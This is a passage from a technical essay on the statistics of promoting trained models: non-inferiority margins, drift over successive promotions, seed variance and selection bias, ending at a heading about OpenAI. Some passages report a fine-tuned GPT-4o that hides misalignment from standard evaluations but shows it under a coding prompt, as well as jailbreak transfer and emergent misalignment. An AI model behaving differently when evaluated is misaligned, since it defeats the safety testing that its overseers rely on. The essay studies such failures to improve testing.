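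Some machine-learning papers instead base the margin on measurement variation. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of probe, small models that read information from a larger model's internal states. Its margin of 0.03 is twice a tolerance measured in the same research. That may be reasonable for a claim about probes, but an increase in harmful answers can do serious harm even when it is small compared with measurement variation.

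A safety margin must also be smaller than the whole effect of safety training. Suppose safety training lowered a model's rate of harmful answers from 12 to 2 percent. With a margin of 10 points, a model with no safety training could count as non-inferior. Requiring the candidate to keep half the effect, as is usual in heart-drug trials, would still allow a rate of 7 percent. The European Medicines Agency objects to justifying a margin by such a fraction alone, because a large original benefit does not make a large loss acceptable.

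The FDA allows a wider margin if the new drug has another important benefit, such as fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency does not accept an assumed benefit as a reason for a wider margin when the trial is being planned, and wants the company to demonstrate the benefit separately. The European position is safer for model promotion, because a team that relaxes the safety margin in expectation of better reasoning would keep the looser margin even if reasoning did not improve.

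### Absolute and relative margins

A margin can be absolute, such as 1 percentage point, or relative, such as 25 percent more harmful answers than the incumbent gives. When the incumbent's rate is low, the choice matters a great deal:

| Incumbent's rate | Highest rate allowed, 1-point margin | Highest rate allowed, 25% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 25% |
| 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.25% |

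For the safest incumbent, the absolute margin allows six times as many harmful answers. For the least safe incumbent, the relative margin is too loose because it allows an increase of 5 points. A team can require the candidate to meet both margins, so that the stricter one applies at every rate of harmful answers.

The FDA changed from absolute to relative margins for drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Past trials had shown that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points, and the margin for a new drug was half of this, or 1.05 points. But heart-attack deaths were falling as general care improved, so the same proportional benefit saved fewer lives per hundred patients. A fixed margin of 1.05 points could eventually have exceeded streptokinase's entire benefit. For a later drug, the FDA therefore required evidence that the death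 rate was less than 1.14 times that of the existing treatment. The trial's upper limit for this ratio was 1.104.

To test a relative margin R, such as 1.25, a team can check whether the upper end of the interval for (candidate's rate − R × incumbent's rate) is below zero. At an incumbent rate of 0.2 percent, R = 1.25 allows an increase of only 0.05 percentage points. Even if the seed made no difference and every prompt were new, the team would need about 126,000 answers from each recipe for 80 percent power.

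### Checking that the test can find a difference

Careless measurement can hide a real loss in a non-inferiority test and let the candidate pass, whereas in a superiority test it usually hides a real improvement and makes the candidate fail. *Through the looking glass* points out that a successful superiority trial demonstrates its own ability to detect a difference, which medical researchers call assay sensitivity, while a non-inferiority trial has no such internal check.

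An automatic judge can shrink differences in this way. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. Measured differences are then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times their true size. A true increase of 1.2 points is measured as 0.96, which falls within a 1-point margin, and adding runs does not correct this. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the judge's agreement with human labels was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

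Anything that makes the two arms more alike has a similar effect. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10 percent of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. A team that wants to know whether the models themselves differ would create the same problem by testing both behind a filter that blocks most harmful answers.

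The European Medicines Agency considers adding a third group on placebo the best scientific design, though leaving patients untreated is often unethical. A team can avoid that problem with models because it can run an unsafe one in a closed test. It can include a model known to be worse by slightly more than the margin and check that this model does not pass.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* includes a control of this type, a simpler router whose loss differed from another design's by 0.033, with a 90 percent interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The interval excludes zero, so the measurements could detect a difference. But it lies within the loosest of the paper's three margins, 0.05, so the control would also have counted as equivalent at that margin.

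### Small losses over successive promotions

Once a team promotes a slightly less safe candidate, the next candidate has to match only that model. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes the same cycle in medicine, where a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials. If each of ten promoted models gives harmful answers 0.5 points more often than the one before, the rate rises by 5 points in total, even though each step was only half of a 1-point margin. If the rate instead grows by 10 percent of its current value with each promotion, after ten promotions it is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times the original.

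If the number of runs gives an equally safe candidate an 80 percent chance of passing, one that is less safe by half the margin still passes about 34 percent of the time. These losses may not cancel out over many promotions. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, even harmless training data consistently made models less safe.

Medical trials provide some evidence that margins alone do not prevent this. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concluded that the choice of margin does not keep treatment effects from degrading on average. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* found that trials of coronary stents and heart valves often allowed relative margins above 1.5, and warns about testing each generation only against the last. Two successive margins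 of 1.5 would allow 2.25 times the original risk.

*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original placebo-controlled trials of the reference drug. This requires a drug company to assume that the old drug still works as well as it did in those trials. A model team can avoid this assumption by keeping the reference model's weights and running the model on the current test. The team could require every candidate to be within 1 point of both the incumbent and a fixed reference, so that the 1-point limit also applies to the total decline across promotions.

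Later promotions need more runs when the reference is fixed. If the incumbent is already 0.5 points worse than the reference, a candidate as safe as the incumbent needs four times as many runs to show that it is within 1 point of the reference as it would if both were as safe as the reference. The reference also has to be safe enough. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* argues that showing a treatment matches one with little evidence behind it usually adds little knowledge. A team therefore needs an upper limit on the harmful-answer rate as well, whatever the reference scores.

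### Rules with several gates

Promotion rules usually cover several metrics. If the candidate must pass a gate for every metric, the team can test each one at the usual 5 percent level without correcting for multiple tests. A candidate that is unacceptable on some metric has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that metric's gate, and the other gates can only lower its chance of promotion.

Requiring a candidate to pass every gate makes good candidates fail more often. With four independent gates and 80 percent power on each, a candidate that deserves to pass all four does so only 0.8⁴ = 41 percent of the time. In practice, the same runs supply the scores for every gate, so the results are rarely independent, and the figure could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent depending on how they are related. To reach 80 percent overall with independent gates, each gate needs 94.6 percent power. In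 the example with a spread of 0.008 and a margin of 0.01, this raises the number of runs needed to show non-inferiority from 8 to 14 per recipe, before the small-sample correction.

If a significant improvement on any one metric is enough for promotion, false promotions become more common as metrics are added. When the candidate is no better than the incumbent on any of k independent metrics, and each test has a 5 percent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

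| Number of metrics | Good candidate passes all, 80% power each | Candidate with no real gain wins at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 10% |
| 4 | 41% | 19% |
| 9 | 13% | 37% |

The simplest correction divides the 5 percent error rate by the number of metrics. With four metrics, each test has an error rate of 1.25 percent and needs about 54 percent more runs for the same power. Many rules require the candidate to pass every safety gate and to improve on at least one capability metric. Under those rules, only the capability tests need the correction.

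Averaging the metrics into one score avoids both problems but can hide a loss on one of them. In Knopov's comparison, the average difference over five image collections was 0.0056, well within the margin of 0.01. But the modified method was better by 0.028 on one collection and worse by 0.012 on another. A team that averages over categories of harm could similarly promote a model that refuses more requests for hate speech but gives more help with weapons. The team needs a separate gate for any category in which it would not accept such a trade, and it has to count that gate when deciding how many runs to train.

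## Rare failures and the worst run

In an invented example, a team trains eight runs of a recipe. Seven give harmful answers to 1 percent of the test prompts, and the eighth does so on 17 percent. The average is 3 percent, so the recipe passes a gate that allows an average of 4 percent. But no run has a rate near 3 percent, and anyone who trains this recipe once gets either a fairly safe model or a dangerous one.

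Teke found a similar spread in his Turkish chat model. On one release gate, the "identity gate", three seeds of the released recipe failed 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials each. The average was 10, so a gate allowing an average of 12 failures would have passed the recipe. Test noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 2.8 failures, but the observed one was 7.5, so most of the spread came from differences between the training runs.

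Harm can be rare across prompts or across training runs. A model may fail on only one in a thousand dangerous requests, which a team can discover by testing that model on more prompts. But if a recipe produces a dangerous model once in twenty runs, the team can discover this only by repeating the training.

### No failures in 300 prompts

If a model's true failure rate is q, the chance that it passes m independent prompts without a failure is (1 − q)ᵐ. The 95 percent upper limit for q is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

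q = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

With 300 prompts, the limit is 0.99 percent. In the earlier example of 200,000 requests a month, a model that gave no harmful answers in the test could therefore still give nearly 2,000 a month. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for a side effect that no patient in a small medical trial has had. For large m, the limit is close to 3/m, a shortcut that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts to samples above 30.

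*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the formula to check a detector of AI-written text and calculates that a limit below 0.1 percent requires 2,995 clean items. The team has to fix the number of items before seeing results, and the items have to be independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the model treats all wordings of a request alike, the team has only 30 independent observations and the limit rises to 9.5 percent.

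The limit also depends on how well the test detects failures. If the automatic judge catches only 90 percent of harmful answers, 300 unflagged answers give an upper limit of 1.1 percent on the harmful rate, instead of 0.99 percent.

Sampling one answer per prompt measures the failure rate per answer, which matters less if users can ask again. If a prompt has a 10 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, a single sample will be harmless nine times in ten, but a user who sends the prompt ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1 matched the verdict from many samples only 90.3 percent of the time. A team worried about persistent users can sample ten answers to each prompt and count the prompt as failed if any is harmful.

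The prompts also have to resemble the ones that trigger the failure. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard evaluation. But with a system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training data, it was substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions, a failure that more standard prompts would not have revealed.

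Some failures are too rare to measure by counting, since showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million prompts without a failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) builds on a method that instead extrapolates from the riskiest answers in a test set to the worst ones likely in use. The paper shows that fine-tuning can make these forecasts more accurate. In one test game, their squared errors were about 60 times smaller on average. Since fine-tuning can also change how extreme a model's worst answers are, a forecast for one run may not hold for the next.

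### No bad runs in five

The same formula applies to runs once the team has defined a bad run, for instance as one with a harmful-answer rate above 3 percent. If none of n independent runs is bad, the 95 percent upper confidence limit for the share of bad runs is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The last two columns of the table give the chance of seeing no bad runs when the true share is 5 or 20 percent.

| Runs | Upper limit for the share of bad runs if none is bad | Chance that none is bad, true share 5% | Chance that none is bad, true share 20% |
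|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 63% | 86% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 11% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 5% | under 0.1% |

Testing each run on more prompts cannot lower these limits. A team that tests five runs on 10,000 prompts each and sees no harmful answer has strong evidence that those five models rarely give harmful answers, but up to 45 percent of the recipe's other runs could still be bad.

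Failure rates of this size do occur. In *Through the Looking Glass: Directly Reading and Writing Transformers* (2026), three of eight pretraining runs that differed only in their seeds failed to converge. The 95 percent upper limit for the true failure rate is 71 percent. If the true rate were 3 in 8, a team that trained three seeds would still see no failure 24 percent of the time.

### Requiring every seed to pass

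If a cautious team promotes a recipe only when every seed passes, the recipe is more likely to be promoted when the team runs fewer seeds. If a share b of the recipe's runs are bad and the test always detects them, all n seeds pass with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. With 20 percent bad runs, the recipe passes 80 percent of the time with one seed and 11 percent of the time with ten. If the team uses three seeds and can try again after a failure, a second attempt raises the chance of passing from 51 to 76 percent.

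The team can remove this incentive by fixing the number of seeds in advance and counting every run it starts. It can choose the number based on the claim it wants to make. If every run passes, 5 runs are enough to show that fewer than half of all runs are bad, 14 to show fewer than 20 percent, 29 to show fewer than 10 percent and 59 to show fewer than 5 percent.

Strict rules also reject good recipes. If only 1 percent of a recipe's runs are bad, all 59 pass just 55 percent of the time. The team can allow for an occasional bad run by planning more runs. To show that fewer than 30 percent of runs are bad, it needs either 9 runs with none bad or 14 with at most one bad. A recipe with 5 percent bad runs passes the 9-run test 63 percent of the time and the 14-run test 85 percent of the time. The team has to choose between the two tests before it starts.

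Test noise makes the all-seeds-pass rule stricter than it looks. Suppose every run of a recipe has a true harmful-answer rate of 2 percent and the limit is 3 percent. On 200 fresh prompts, a run exceeds the limit by chance 11 percent of the time, so five runs all pass only 56 percent of the time. With 1,000 prompts each, they all pass about 94 percent of the time. More prompts do help here, because fewer good runs fail by chance.

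### Rules on the mean, a quantile or a tolerance limit

Other rules test different claims about the same scores. In the section on test noise, the five example runs with fresh prompts had harmful-answer rates of 0.8, 1.4, 2.1, 2.4 and 3.3 percent, with a mean of 2.0 percent and a standard deviation of 0.96 points. The table applies four rules to these rates, using a limit of 4 percent and 95 percent confidence.

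| Rule | What a pass would show | Assumption about the spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for the mean is below 4% | The average run is below 4% | The mean of five runs is roughly normal | 2.9%, passes |
| Every seed is below 4% | At most 45% of runs are above 4% | None | Highest is 3.3%, passes |
| The 95% quantile is below 4% | At least 95% of runs are below 4% | None | Needs at least 59 runs |
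| Normal upper tolerance limit is below 4% | At least 95% of runs are below 4% | Single runs follow a normal distribution | 6.0%, fails |

All four rules assume independent runs. A rule based on the mean works for judging total harm across many retrained models, but it gives little information about any one of them.

A quantile rule requires a given share of runs, such as 95 percent, to score below a limit. Without assumptions about the distribution of scores, the only evidence about high scores from five runs is their maximum. The probability that all n runs fall below the 95 percent quantile is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops under 5 percent at 59 runs. With 59 or more runs, the maximum is therefore an upper limit for that quantile with 95 percent confidence. Requiring the maximum to stay below 4 percent is the same as requiring every seed to pass. With five runs, the maximum is an upper limit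 at that confidence only for the median.

A tolerance limit is a bound that, with a stated confidence, covers a stated share of all runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the upper limit is the mean plus k standard deviations. To cover 95 percent of runs with 95 percent confidence, k is 7.66 with three runs, 4.20 with five and 2.91 with ten, and it approaches 1.645 as the number of runs grows. For the five runs, the upper limit is 2.0 + 4.20 × 0.96 = 6.0 percent. Without assuming a normal distribution, a limit with the same coverage and confidence would require 54 more runs, so the result depends on how well that assumption holds.

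Reporting the worst score is a simpler precaution. *Cooking Up Risks* (2026) trained a filter for dangerous food-safety requests with three seeds, and its main text reports the run with the lowest accuracy on unfamiliar data. A fourth run could still do worse. Each of four runs of the same recipe is equally likely to be the worst, so the probability is 1/4. After n runs, the probability that the next run is worse than all of them is 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of scores.

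### When scores fall into two groups

Formulas that assume a normal distribution fail badly when most runs are good and a few are terrible. Suppose one in eight runs of the recipe from the opening has a rate of 17 percent, while the others average 1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The true mean is then 3 percent. All five runs in a sample will be good 51 percent of the time, and the team will then typically calculate an upper limit of 1.3 percent for the mean and a tolerance limit of 2.3 percent. Both are far too low, so limits with a nominal confidence of 95 percent are wrong about half the time. If one of the five runs is bad, the tolerance limit jumps to about 34 percent, twice the rate of the recipe's worst runs.

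In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose which of two to four software functions matched a user's request. In one version the model also learned to imitate the scores of a larger model, and its five seeds reached accuracies of 31.5, 48.7, 62.2, 81.1 and 82.0 percent. The mean was 61.1 and the standard deviation 22.1, so assuming a normal distribution, the range covering 95 percent of runs would extend to 104 percent. In another version, one of three seeds scored 0.9 percent because the model stopped writing before it named a function, while the other two averaged 85 percent. Three of the seven versions that used extra training objectives had at least one seed below 55 percent.

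Sumit and colleagues call this pattern bimodal, meaning the scores form two peaks. Five seeds are too few to tell two peaks from one wide spread, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used 80 seeds per setting. They replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. With 10 percent questions in the mix, one group of models scored near zero because it never learned the answer format, and another scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. The loss, a continuous measure, also had two peaks (p < 0.001). With more than 20 percent questions, all 80 models scored near or above the guessing level.

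A higher average can therefore mean that good runs got better or that fewer runs failed. A team that suspects its runs fall into two groups should report the share of bad runs separately from the average of the good ones, and use the formula for counts to put a bound on that share. It has to define a bad run before looking at the results it wants to explain. For example, *Through the Looking Glass* separated its eight pretraining runs by the quality of their predictions before computing its main measurements, and still reported the failed runs.

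The evidence that harmful behaviour has two peaks across seeds is weaker, because safety studies train fewer runs. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained an image generator five times on data without unsafe images, and two seeds settled at lower rates of unsafe output than the other three. The training seed accounted for 55 percent of the variance there, but only 6 percent when 1.21 percent of the training images were unsafe, so a candidate recipe's results may spread quite differently from the incumbent's. Schreiber and Goldstein found significant emergent misalignment with only one of two seeds in three models, but the other seed's gap was also positive in each, so the split may come only from the significance cutoff. Fraser and colleagues measured harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 over five seeds, which could easily come from a single peak.

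### Bad runs that never ship

One objection to all these rules is that users receive only one set of weights, so a bad model that the team deletes after testing harms nobody. If 20 percent of runs are bad and the team can recognise them, it needs 1.25 runs on average to get a good one, so the bad runs use a little extra compute. Rejecting a good checkpoint because other seeds failed would delay a safer model without benefiting its users. This objection is largely right for a decision about one checkpoint, provided that the team tests the shipped weights themselves.

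But a team that adopts the recipe will train it again, with the same risk of a bad run each time. If 20 percent of runs are bad, ten retrainings have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one bad model, and the final test has to catch every one. Suppose that test catches 95 percent of bad models and rejects no good ones, and the team retrains until a model passes. Then 1.2 percent of released models are bad, and the chance of at least one bad model in ten releases is 12 percent. If only 2 percent of runs are bad, that chance falls to about 1 percent with the same test. The share of bad runs matters even more if the team passes the recipe on to others who test less thoroughly.

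How much a model changes when it is retrained depends on which training stages the team repeats. Chang and colleagues took the 10 percent of jailbreak prompts that worked best on one model and tested them on others. On models with the same base and a new safety-training seed, the prompts worked 99.4 percent as often as on the original model. After a new pretraining run on the same data, they worked 93.1 percent as often. Earlier runs are therefore a better guide to the next fine-tune of the same base than to a fine-tune of its successor, and a count of bad runs on the old base does not apply to the new one.

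A team that needs only one good model can ship it even if other seeds produced bad runs, but it should record that it approved those weights and not the training recipe. Before scheduling the recipe for regular retraining, the team should decide what share of bad runs its final test can safely handle, then train enough seeds to show that the true share is lower.

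## Approving one particular checkpoint

When a team does several training runs and ships the model with the highest score, that score usually overstates how good the model is. A team that does only one run can measure its model as accurately as it likes, but it can't tell how much of the result came from the seed.

### Why the best run scores lower next time

In an invented example, a team trains five runs of a recipe whose average accuracy is 80 percent and tests each run on a separate set of 500 questions. The runs' true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The test noise has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.79 points, so the standard deviation of the observed scores is √(1² + 1.79²), or 2.05 points. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring run will appear about 2.4 points better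 than the recipe's average.

Most of that lead is luck. A run comes first partly because it is a good model and partly because its 500 questions happened to suit it. The seed variance is 1 squared point out of a total variance of 4.2, or 24 percent, so on average only about 0.6 of the 2.4 points will remain when the team tests the model on new questions.

The general formula, called shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the average, is

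estimated true score = recipe average + σ²/(σ² + v) × (observed score − recipe average)

where σ² is the seed variance and v the test-noise variance. The table applies it to the winner for different numbers of runs and questions. All figures are points above the recipe's average.

| Runs to choose from | Apparent lead, 500 questions each | True lead | Apparent lead, 5,000 questions each | True lead |
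|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

With 500 questions per run, training 20 runs instead of five raises the winner's true score by only 0.3 points. Keeping five runs and asking each ten times as many questions raises it by 0.4 points and probably costs much less. Asking more questions also makes the choice more reliable, since the higher-scoring of two runs is truly better 66 percent of the time with 500 questions each and 84 percent of the time with 5,000.

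If all runs answer the same questions, an easy test set raises every score together and doesn't affect which run wins. The winner's lead is then less inflated, though the easy questions still raise its score.

A team has to estimate the parts of the formula from the runs. Suppose the five scores were 77.4, 79.0, 79.8, 81.0 and 82.8 percent. Their average is 80.0 and their sample variance is 4.16, of which test noise accounts for 3.2. The seed variance is then about 0.96, so the fraction to keep is 0.96/4.16 = 0.23. The estimate for the winner is therefore 80.6 instead of 82.8.

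But five runs are too few to make this estimate reliable. In this example, the sample variance would be below the test noise about 45 percent of the time. The estimated seed variance would then be zero, and the formula would treat all five models as equally good.

### A fresh test for the winner

A safer approach is to retest the chosen checkpoint on questions that were not used to choose it. The new score is right on average no matter how many runs the team chose from, and the team doesn't need to estimate the seed variance. The 95 percent interval is still ±3.5 points with 500 new questions, and ±1.1 with 5,000. The team can save questions by using a modest test to choose among the runs and a large one only for the winner.

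The fresh test works only once. If the winner fails and the team tries the runner-up on the same questions, those questions become part of the selection, and the score of whichever model finally passes will again be too high.

Verma describes this kind of drop in a model he trained to answer questions by searching for information. He had been comparing checkpoints from different training steps on about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7 percent on TriviaQA and 41.7 percent on another dataset. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6 and 35.0 percent.

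The whole drop on TriviaQA is four answers out of 36, from 24 right (66.7 percent) to 20 (55.6 percent). A model whose true score is 55.6 percent gets at least 24 right about 12 percent of the time. If six such checkpoints each answered 36 separate questions, at least one would probably get at least 24 right. Verma was choosing among stages of training, but choosing among seeds produces the same bias.

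He now uses 500 questions to choose checkpoints because a score near 50 percent then has an interval of ±4.4 points, which he considers narrow enough to separate two models that are 5 points apart. But the difference between two such scores on separate questions has an interval of ±6.2 points, so a 5-point gap could still be due to chance. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows this interval, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference.

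The second test also has to follow the same procedure as the first. Verma tested the step-750 model twice with 500 questions per dataset, and it averaged 30.8 percent across all datasets in one test and 23.1 percent in the other. He hasn't explained the difference, which may come from how the software extracted the answers or from how the instructions described the search tool. A team that changes such details between choosing a model and retesting it can't tell how much of a drop in score comes from selection.

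### Ten candidate runs against one incumbent run

Selection also distorts the comparison with the current model. Suppose a candidate recipe is as good as the current one, and the team compares the best of ten candidate runs with the current recipe's only run. All eleven scores come from the same distribution, so a candidate run scores highest ten times in eleven, or 91 percent of the time, even though the candidate recipe is no better. In the example with 500 questions, the best candidate run's average lead is 3.2 points, of which about 0.8 is real.

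The real part of the checkpoint's lead is a legitimate reason to ship that checkpoint, if a fresh test confirms the lead. It isn't evidence that the recipe is better, since nine more runs of the incumbent recipe would probably have produced an equally good model. To support a claim about the recipe, the team should compare each recipe's average across all its runs.

A team that always trains ten runs and ships the best could compare recipes by their best of ten, but this favours recipes whose results vary more between seeds. With perfect measurement, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the recipe's mean. Suppose the incumbent has a seed standard deviation of 1 point, and a new recipe has a mean 1 point lower but a standard deviation of 2 points. The new recipe's best run would on average be 2.1 points above the incumbent's mean, compared with 1.5 for the incumbent's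 best run. This may be acceptable for capability, but the new recipe's bad runs are also worse, which matters to anyone who trains it only once.

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* showed early on how much searching over seeds can improve scores. The researchers fine-tuned BERT 625 times on each of three language tasks and 225 times on a fourth, changing only the seeds. On RTE, their best run scored 77.3 percent, while earlier papers had reported about 70 percent for the same model. On MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the best BERT run scored 91.4, higher than the published results for three newer models (89.2, 90.9 and 90.9).

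The average best score kept rising with the number of runs, up to the largest number tried. It also rose when each run was tested more often during training, up to 30 times, because that gave more checkpoints to choose from. The best run was chosen and scored on the same small validation sets, with 277 items for RTE and 409 for MRPC, so some of the improvement is probably selection bias. The paper also acknowledges that the newer models would probably have improved from a similar search, so BERT's lead on MRPC is weak evidence that it is the better model.

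### Ways of choosing the run to ship

The obvious choice is the run with the highest capability score, but a team can also take the median run, name a seed before training, or choose only among runs that pass the safety tests. The table compares these four options in the example with five runs and 500 questions. It assumes that three of the five runs pass the safety tests and that safety is unrelated to capability.

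| Way of choosing | Average true score, compared with the recipe's average | How much the observed score overstates it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest capability score of all five | +0.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Highest capability score of the three that pass safety | +0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Median run | 0 | 0 |
| Seed named before training | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the five models' weights | Unknown until tested | No score yet |

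Choosing a checkpoint by capability alone is risky if the seeds that raise capability also tend to raise the rate of harmful answers. If the tests are accurate, the correlation between capability and the rate of harmful answers is 0.5, and that rate has a spread of 2 points across seeds, the most capable of five runs would give harmful answers 1.2 points more often than the average run.

Promoting the median run gives up the gain from picking the best one, but the median run's score needs no correction for selection, because good and bad luck are equally likely to have put a run in the middle. It also reduces the chance of promoting a failed run. If 20 percent of a recipe's runs fail and score below the others, the median of five is a failed run only 6 percent of the time. But a run with typical capability scores may still have unusual safety results.

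Naming the seed in advance also avoids selection bias and removes any temptation to keep training new seeds until a good run appears. The team can still train other seeds to learn about the recipe. However, the named run may be a bad one, so the team also needs to name a second choice in advance.

A seed chosen for its past results would be less representative. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, one set of starting weights for the last layer ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth. Choosing that seed again for a similar task might well produce a good model, but its score would probably overstate what the recipe achieves with other seeds.

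Choosing the most capable run among those that pass the safety tests is usually the best option, but that run then needs fresh safety tests too. Suppose a safety test passes an unacceptable model 5 percent of the time. If all five runs are unacceptable and each is tested on separate prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. With ten runs, it is 40 percent. Requiring the chosen model to pass a second test on new prompts, with the same error rate, lowers the chance of approving an unacceptable model to 5 percent or less.

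A team could instead ship the run with the lowest rate of harmful answers. In the five-run example from the section on test noise, most of the variance came from the seeds, so shrinkage raises the safest run's estimated rate only from 0.8 to about 1.1 percent, still well below the average of 2.0 percent. Choosing the run with the lowest rate is worthwhile when the runs really differ and the tests can detect the difference. The team loses little by naming a seed in advance if test noise causes most of the spread.

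In a search for the best run, unpromising runs can be stopped early. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* found that weak runs could often be identified early in training, and that stopping them saved compute. But the stopped runs have no final scores, so averaging only the completed runs would make the recipe look better and more consistent across seeds than it is.

Averaging the weights of several runs creates a new, untested checkpoint, and its score may not be close to the average of the original scores. With LoRA, for instance, the change to the model's weights is the product of two small matrices. With single numbers in place of the matrices, one run might learn 2 × 3 = 6 and another (−2) × (−3) = 6. Both runs make the same change, but averaging each factor separately gives 0 × 0 = 0, which leaves the base model unchanged. Averaging the products avoids this failure, but the score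 can still differ from the average because a model's answers don't change in proportion to its weights.

The averaged model needs the full set of capability and safety tests. It also counts as one run of a larger recipe, "train five models and average them". To learn how much that recipe's results vary, the team would have to repeat the whole procedure with new seeds.

### When there is only one run

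A single run can support a strong claim about the model it produced. In another invented example, a candidate and the incumbent answer the same 5,000 questions. Only the candidate is right on 450 of them and only the incumbent on 300, so the candidate scores 3.0 points higher. The standard error depends only on the questions where their results differ and is √(750 − 150²/5,000)/5,000, or 0.55 points. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.9 to 4.1 points, so the team can conclude that these weights do better than the incumbent's on questions like these.

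The same result is much weaker evidence about the recipes. If both have a seed standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of √(2 × 2²) = 2.8 points from the seeds alone. With test noise added, the interval for the difference between recipes runs from −2.6 to 8.6 points. The 2-point figure has to come from outside this comparison, because a single run of each recipe gives no estimate of its spread. The team should not attribute the gain to its new data or expect the next training run to repeat it, and one safe model doesn't show that bad runs are rare.

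One of Verma's conditions for promoting a checkpoint is that its gain exceeds the smallest gain that the available number of seeds can detect. With his planning value of 5 points for the spread and one run of each recipe, a gain would have to be about 20 points to have an 80 percent chance of detection. Few fine-tunes improve on their predecessor by that much. The condition is reasonable for claiming that the recipe is better, but it is too strict for shipping one checkpoint, since the team can test the weights directly.

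Verma considers some claims from a single seed honest. His example is EAGLE-3, which speeds up a large language model by having a small model draft several words ahead for the large one to check. The measured result is how many drafted words the large model accepts at a time. It varied little between prompts (a standard deviation of 0.082) and changed by only 1.6 percentage points between sampling temperatures. Verma calculated one bound by resampling the prompts and another from the temperatures, took the larger, and reported the result to within 2 points.

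He also accepts a single-seed measurement of speed if it covers repeated batches. He does not accept a single seed as evidence of a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning, or of a method's stability across runs, because both depend on how the next run would turn out.

These distinctions are sound, but he is wrong that low variation within a trial can show that the variation between seeds must be small. Low variation between prompts shows only that the team has measured this system accurately. Retraining the small drafting model with a new seed could change the acceptance length by more than 2 points, and nothing in the first trial would have revealed it. A single-seed claim is therefore safe when it describes a finished system, whatever quantity it reports.

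Verma adds that a result may fail to reproduce because a software library has changed. If the team records the model revision, library versions and test script, it can check for this before attributing the failure to the seed.

### Borrowing the spread from smaller models

A team that can train a large model only once may be able to train a small one ten times and use the spread of its scores to estimate the large model's. How well this works depends on how similar the two setups are. The team has to evaluate both models on the same test, because even one model's spread can differ widely between tests, as BERT's did between the sentiment test and RTE.

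Training settings may also affect the spread across seeds. Verma found a smaller spread with 4-bit weights, but he used only four seeds, so the difference could be chance. That uncertainty is a reason not to carry such figures from one setting to another. It also isn't clear whether larger models have more or less spread, because the few measurements on them don't agree.

A borrowed standard deviation is more useful for checking how fragile a conclusion is. In the single-run example with a 3.0-point lead, the interval for the difference between the recipes would exclude zero only if the seed standard deviation were below about 1.0 point. Suppose a small model on the same task had a standard deviation of 0.5 points over five seeds. The 95 percent interval for that estimate extends to 1.4 points, so the lead could still be due to the seeds even if model size did not affect the variation between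 seeds. With ten seeds, the interval extends only to 0.9 points. The conclusion then depends on the large model varying no more than the small one, and the team should state this assumption next to the result.

Repeating only the last stage of training on the large model is often better than borrowing. Chang and colleagues found that a new safety-training seed changed a model far less than a new pretraining run did, and the last stage usually takes much less compute than pretraining. Three or four repeats would show how much the result varies for the base model the team uses.

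### How OpenAI decides

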